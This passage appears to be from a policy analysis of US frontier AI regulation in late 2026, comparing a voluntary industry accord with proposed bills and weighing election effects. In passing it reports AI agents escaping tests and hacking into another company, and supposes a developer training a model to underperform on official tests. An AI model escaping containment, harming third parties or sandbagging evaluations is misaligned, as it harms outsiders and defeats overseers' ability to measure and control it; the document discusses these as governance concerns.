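| Who is bound | The six companies that signed | Nobody, though developers of closed models can volunteer | Every developer above the computing threshold, with more duties for larger ones |
| Who checks | The company's own team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Federal agencies | An outside auditor for large developers, plus a licensed verifier for the largest |
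| What is published | Whatever the company chooses | Nothing so far | A report on each new model, and large developers' safety frameworks |
| What happens on a breach | No penalty | No formal penalty | A fine of up to $1 million per violation, for each day |
| How long it lasts | As long as the companies keep to it | Until a president changes the order | Until Congress repeals it |

The accord binds only the companies that sign it, so a company that doesn't want to be bound can decline. Microsoft attended the August meeting and had agreed to CAISI's tests, but it did not sign the accord. Amazon did not sign it either. A new company that raised enough money to train a frontier model next year would have no obligations under the accord, but the FRONTIER Act would apply to it automatically.

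To see what difference a penalty and publication make, suppose an auditor finds that a company's test environment leaks. Fixing it would delay a profitable model by six weeks, and a rival is about to release a similar one. Under the accord, the auditor tells the board committee, which may order the delay. If it doesn't, people outside the company may never learn that there was a choice. Under the FRONTIER Act, if the company were one of the largest developers, it would risk a fine for failing to respond to its verifier.

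A voluntary agreement can outlast an executive order when the president changes. Within days of returning to office in 2025, Trump revoked a Biden order that had required AI companies to run safety tests and share the results. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary testing agreements from the Biden years survived, because neither the companies nor the new administration chose to end them. A statute is harder to remove than either, although a hostile administration can still decline to enforce it.

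### The case for voluntary measures

The clearest advantage of the voluntary measures is speed. The White House took two months to produce its review framework and two weeks to get from Johnson's announcement to a signed accord. The FRONTIER Act would have given companies a year just to publish their safety frameworks. For anyone who took Amodei's forecast of 6 to 12 months seriously, even a weak commitment in September had some value, because a strong duty in late 2027 would come too late.

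Companies also know their systems better than Congress does, and they can change a standard at their next meeting when a new danger appears. They could build on existing work. Deutscher noted that the start-up AIUC had released a framework for AI safety audits in 2025, with input from AI companies and more than 250 executives of large firms. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

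Supporters also thought companies had a commercial reason to keep their word. Huang said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned", and Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Altman said the same day that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay would not leave it short of money.

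### The case against relying on them

The argument from trust assumes that customers can identify and reward careful companies, but the accord lets every company keep its audits private. Customers would see all six companies make the same claim, that an independent auditor had checked their controls. The companies also lack a strong commercial reason to prevent harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face, which was not paying OpenAI to keep its agents contained.

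Secrecy causes the same problem among the companies. The employees who wrote in July thought no company wanted to slow down alone. An agreement can help, because each company gives something up on condition that the others do too. But Anthropic would have no way to check whether xAI had fixed a problem that xAI's auditor found, and a company that suspects its rivals of cheating has less reason to accept a delay. Government inspectors or published audits would let each company check whether the others were complying.

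Anthropic's share prospectus, which leaked that week, warned investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu noted. The law requires companies to disclose serious risks to people who buy their shares, but the accord would not require Anthropic to tell the public what its auditors had found about those risks.

The signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law, and that they would take them "regardless of whether this is required". This weakened one argument against a statute, perhaps unintentionally, because companies that have promised to pay for outside audits cannot easily claim that a law requiring them would be crippling. They could still object to fines, vague definitions or a regulator with too much power. Ted Cruz raised the last objection on the same day, when he blocked Warner's bill.

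### Evidence of compliance

Trump said at the signing that he was considering a ten-person AI safety committee and would soon name an AI czar. On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton's agencies know a good deal about foreign hackers and Chinese AI, but the accord doesn't give them, or anyone else in government, a right to see the auditors' reports.

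By early December there was no sign that any of the six companies had published an audit under the accord or named an auditor because of it. This does not show that they had broken their word, because the accord sets no deadline and two months is a short time to hire an auditor and finish a serious review. The companies may also have done a great deal in private.

Compliance will be hard to judge even later. The signatories already followed several of the practices, so a company could keep its promise by changing very little, and outsiders would be unable to tell whether the accord had worked. The most convincing evidence would be a company delaying a model because an auditor had found a serious fault. Publishing a list of each company's auditors and committee members would be a start, and would reveal no trade secrets. Amodei, at least, did not think the accord was enough, and in November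 he published his plan for legislation.

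## What the election changed: voters, new majorities and stronger bills

In a pre-election Verasight poll, 63% of Americans favored slowing AI development and 5% favored speeding it up. On November 3, voters gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. Within a month, members of Congress had put forward three bills on frontier AI that went further than most of those from September. The summer's incidents and warnings probably explain the stronger bills at least as well as the election does.

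### What voters wanted

People who told pollsters that AI should slow down might have wanted a legal pause, fewer data centers or fewer chatbots in schools, so the 63% figure does not measure support for any particular bill. Several of the September bills would hardly have slowed AI development. The 5% figure is more useful to a politician because it suggests that a member who voted for modest limits would have offended very few people who wanted faster development.

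Voters in a second poll similarly wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) summarized the poll, which was their own, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, the December 4 issue of the AI newsletter Transformer.

Neither result shows how much the issue mattered to people when they voted, since a voter can want AI to slow down and still choose a candidate because of grocery prices. In a letter of November 19, John Hickenlooper, the Colorado Democrat, named three priorities for his party: "affordability, accountability, and AI safety". His account of what people feared from AI began with young people's careers, energy bills and the water that data centers use, and ended with catastrophic accidents (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper, 2026).

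Those everyday worries could produce votes for regulation, but of a different kind from the FRONTIER Act, which would do nothing for a family whose electricity bill had gone up. The House had already responded to that complaint in September with the Ratepayer Protection Act, and a member who had voted for it could tell constituents that Congress was dealing with AI.

### Campaign money and candidates

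The AI industry funded both sides of the debate over AI rules. Leading the Future is a *super PAC*, a political group that may spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it supports candidates who favor light national rules. Public First backs candidates who want stronger safeguards, and Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to the group's political arm. Hashim and colleagues noted that Irwin expected AI money in the 2028 campaign to dwarf what these and other groups spent in the midterms.

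This kind of spending is poor evidence of what voters think about AI. A super PAC that wants a friendly Congress doesn't need to mention AI and will usually advertise on whatever issue sways voters in a district, so a candidate backed by an AI group could win without voters having thought about AI. In 2024, for example, many of the cryptocurrency industry's ads never mentioned cryptocurrency.

Individual races are not much better as evidence. Mark Warner had made AI policy central to his campaign in Virginia, but the state had not elected a Republican senator since 2002, so his race was a weak test of the issue. Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats had just won Senate races in "places like Kansas, Mississippi, and Texas", where they had not won for decades. Gains that widespread suggest a national swing toward the party out of power. Such swings usually depend more on the president and the economy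 than on any one policy.

To show that AI changed results, a researcher would have to compare similar districts where candidates did and did not campaign on AI safety, or ask voters what decided their vote. Without such evidence, the safest conclusion is that AI did Democrats no obvious harm. Politicians may still act on a stronger conclusion. In essays for Transformer's series on the 2028 election, the Republican Nathaniel Moran argued that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast, and the Democrat Lori Trahan argued that her party could not wait until 2028 to deliver safeguards.

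### What the new majorities could and could not do

Two weeks after the vote, Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats "could hold" as many as 56 Senate seats, up from 47, so the final number was apparently still uncertain.

With 56 seats, Democrats would need four Republican votes to reach the 60 required to end debate on a bill, if every Democrat agreed. In September they had needed 13. Josh Hawley had co-written a bill for mandatory testing, and Todd Young had asked the White House for more oversight, so two of the four were at least conceivable. John Thune and Ted Cruz had negotiated over a bill that would let the government block models, but both wanted federal law to override state laws, and Democrats were moving away from that.

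The president's veto, which Donald Trump would hold until January 20, 2029, was a much bigger obstacle. To override him in the Senate, 56 Democrats would need 11 Republicans, down from 20 before the election. In the House, a Democratic majority of about 230 would need about 60. Democrats could end the filibuster with a simple majority and pass an AI bill without any Republican votes, but Trump could still veto it.

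A bill that Trump disliked had a better chance of becoming law if it was attached to one he wanted. Democrats could add AI rules to the annual defense bill, as supporters of a ban on state AI laws had tried to do with the ban in 2025. Trump would then have to veto the whole package to block the rules. He might do that, and the package would still need 60 votes to advance in the Senate.

The new majorities could take other steps without the president, though none would bind AI developers to safety rules. Democratic committee chairs could hold hearings, mark up bills and subpoena AI companies. The House could also create the select committee on AI that Ted Lieu had proposed, which would need only a simple majority.

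### The contest for Senate leader

Hickenlooper had addressed his letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, and used it to make AI an issue in the Democrats' choice of majority leader. He asked for a "day-one plan", with outside evaluation of AI models, measures against cyberattacks and biological threats, and clear rules for holding companies accountable. He also wanted the Senate to consider a select committee to work alongside its existing ones.

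In his strongest proposal, he wrote that the Senate should "consider banning" recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI, to stop AI from advancing beyond people's ability to control it. In September, only Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had proposed anything so sweeping.

A ban on using AI to do AI research would be hard to define. Anthropic's Claude was already writing most of the company's code in June, so a law against any AI contribution would have outlawed the industry's normal practice. A law against research with no human involvement would be easy to evade, because a company could have one employee approve a thousand experiments without reading them. A useful definition would fall somewhere between these, and Hickenlooper did not try to write one.

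His letter mattered mainly because it came while senators were choosing a leader, when both candidates wanted his vote and he could ask for floor time in return. On the same day, House members announced their bipartisan AI safety caucus, and three representatives, including caucus co-leader Don Beyer, published the outline of a bill.

### Amodei's November plan

In September, Dario Amodei had asked for a slowdown without explaining how a law could bring one about. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he asked Congress to require frontier developers to assess the risks of their models, let outsiders test them and accept evaluators inside the company. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training. A developer that built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

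The waiting period is the most original part. If a company finished a much stronger model on March 1, a 90-day wait would bar its researchers from using that model for AI research until May 30, although they could keep using the older one. Safety staff would have three months to study the new model before researchers used it to develop the next one. A company that made two such advances in a year would wait up to 180 days, which would slow the most automated companies considerably. The rule would slow them much less if progress came in small steps, and a developer might be tempted to present one large advance as several small ones.

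Letting the government block training also went well beyond the draft bill Anthropic had been circulating in October. That draft would have required officials to persuade a judge that a disaster was imminent before they could stop a model.

David Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported. Dave Karpf had made a similar charge in September, and it is somewhat persuasive as a criticism of the compulsory assessments and resident evaluators. But the waiting period would mainly affect companies making large advances, including Anthropic. The charge applies better to a limit on the rate of improvement, because the leading company would keep its lead if every developer could improve its models only by a set amount each year.

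Sacks's accusation is about who would benefit from the rules, not about whether AI research was becoming automated too fast for people to supervise. If it was, a rule that also helped Anthropic might still be worth having. Congress could reduce the unfair advantage by exempting companies well behind the frontier.

### Three bills in early December

Sponsors of all three bills wanted a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system for evaluating advanced models and government power to block dangerous ones. They also agreed to leave stronger state laws in force, which Hashim called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

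| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Stage | Revised after the election | Announced for introduction on December 3 | Discussion draft, released December 2 |
| Release of a model | Government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval first | Commerce secretary can block an unacceptably dangerous model |
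| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Limits on the pace of development | No direct limits | No direct limits | Regulator can impose them |

The largest change to the **FRONTIER Act** since July is that it would leave stronger state laws in place. The July version would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and Trahan lost support among Democrats and safety groups as a result. The new version also includes a power to block dangerous models, while the July version relied mainly on published plans, private verifiers and fines.

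Trahan lost Republican support in the process. In July she and Jay Obernolte had introduced the bill with four co-sponsors, for a total of three members from each party. *Congress moves at tech pace* lists the co-sponsors as Scott Peters, Scott Franklin, Suhas Subramanyam and Erin Houchin. Obernolte was not formally on the new version, although Trahan said they were still talking. A single national rule had been one of the July bill's main attractions for Republicans, so its removal may explain why he held back.

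The revised bill is still the least demanding of the three. It sets no binding federal safety standards, which the 20 groups whose September letter ARI published had made their main requirement for any federal law. It would let states go further, as the groups had also asked.

**The MONITOR Act.** Schiff, a California Democrat, had been moving toward a bill since September. The day before Congress returned, his *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) compared AI to social media and foreign interference online, where he thought Congress had failed by letting companies regulate themselves. He praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted a law requiring every AI company to have them. Targeted News Service carried his announcement of the MONITOR Act on December 3.

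He chose a licensing system, which requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The main difference from a power to block releases is that a model stays unreleased if officials do nothing. Licensing therefore protects the public better against officials who ignore a danger, but it harms companies more if the office is short of staff. A president could also use the wait to punish a company he disliked, as Pete Hegseth had tried to punish Anthropic by other means.

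Hashim thought that the MONITOR Act would in effect put the Trump administration's existing approach into law. The August review was officially voluntary, but companies had good reason to comply. If he is right, developers might benefit from Schiff's bill, because it could give them the fixed procedure and deadline they lacked.

**The SAFE AI Act.** The third bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, is the strongest and the only one with sponsors from both parties. Rep. Sara Jacobs objected to letting the industry "police itself" when AI models had escaped from tests and hacked into other companies (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Targeted News Service reported the release of the draft text two weeks after the outline.

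Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and again before release. Models would have to meet government standards, with civil penalties for violations. Evaluators already working inside OpenAI might have asked about its agents' notes in May, but a test scheduled just before internal use could have come too late because the research model was still in training.

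The government would need a capable team at every frontier developer at once, so hiring would be even harder than under Trahan's and Schiff's bills, which leave the testing to private verifiers.

Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties. The sponsors seem to have had in mind victims like Hugging Face, which was such a third party in July. Trahan had proposed something similar in October in her draft of the CLAIM Act.

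### A legal limit on pace

The SAFE AI Act was the first bill to directly address the speed of AI development. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. CAISI could also require set levels of "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim thought would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

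A limit on inputs is the easier of the two to enforce. Officials could, for example, forbid a company to use more than twice as much computing power on its next model as on its last, and check this against records of the company's chips and electricity. But researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, and AI systems that do research may find them faster. A model could therefore improve enormously while its developer stayed within the limit.

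A limit on capabilities addresses the real concern more directly but is much harder to apply. A company cannot always predict how capable a model will be before training it. Officials would also need a reliable way to measure capabilities, and a developer could stay under the limit by training its model to do badly on the official tests. Officials would probably have to use both kinds of limit and revise them often.

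The sponsors left these choices to CAISI. That helps address one of Speaker Johnson's objections to legislating, that a law would go out of date. It also gives the Commerce Department the broad authority over AI that Thune and Cruz had opposed in September. A future president who wanted no limits could tell CAISI not to set any.

### The 18-month wait

Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. If the new Congress took six months to pass it and Trump signed it in July 2027, the main duties would begin in January 2029, the month his term ends. Companies would therefore have almost no duties under the standards before the next president took over, and evaluators would have little time inside the companies. The duties would also begin more than a year after the period in which Amodei had forecast a possible disaster. Hashim called the delay the bill's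 biggest problem.

Some delay is hard to avoid. The government has to hire evaluators, write standards and give companies time to meet them, and a rushed standard could let dangerous models pass. But the sponsors could have started the simpler duties earlier, such as reporting that a company's agents have escaped from a test, because companies do not need 18 months to prepare for that.

The commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. Jacobs described this as a "targeted" power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The power would give some protection while the government built the rest of the system, if the secretary learned of a danger in time and was willing to act. In December 2026 the secretary was still Howard Lutnick, whom Bullock had thought skeptical of AI safety concerns. Until the evaluators arrived, the secretary would also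 depend heavily on what the companies chose to reveal.

Trump had reason to reject all three bills. Each would create a regulator and leave stronger state laws in place, while the White House had asked Congress to create no regulator and to override such laws. Democrats who had argued in September for waiting got stronger proposals, but these were further from anything the president had said he would accept.

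Maloy's support is the best sign that some Republicans could be persuaded. She said that companies should show "they've done their homework" before their systems were widely used, and she welcomed that the bill let Utah and other states set their own safeguards. Republicans have traditionally argued for letting states govern themselves, and that argument could appeal to members who dislike federal regulation but dislike having their own state's laws overridden even more. Seven Republicans had joined the AI safety caucus, but only one Republican had so far put her name to the SAFE AI Act.

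### AI in the lame-duck session

The outgoing Congress had a backlog of AI bills when it returned on November 9. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), eleven had cleared committee over the summer but had not reached the House floor by September 17. None of the three main frontier AI proposals had become law by December 4, and the House was due to finish for the year on December 17.

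The sponsors were preparing for the new Congress in January. Schiff announced his bill a month before the 119th Congress was due to end, so he would almost certainly have to reintroduce it. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer had published a draft so that experts and the relevant committees could suggest changes. Beyer said it was vital for Congress to act swiftly and "get it right".

Members gave much more attention to AI chips in the first week of December. At hearings in both chambers, Republicans and Democrats questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang testified that he had not known of any diversion. The Senate Banking Committee was due to question Lutnick on December 17, and Hashim and colleagues thought subpoenas for Nvidia's board were likely. Congress had not pursued OpenAI nearly as hard over its escaped agents.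 Both parties were already concerned about chip sales to China, and several committees already had the authority to investigate them.

Meanwhile, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had announced in October, gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The September 29 accord had required an auditor but set no date. A developer could meet the deadline by signing a contract, though, and the public would still have no right to read what the auditor found.
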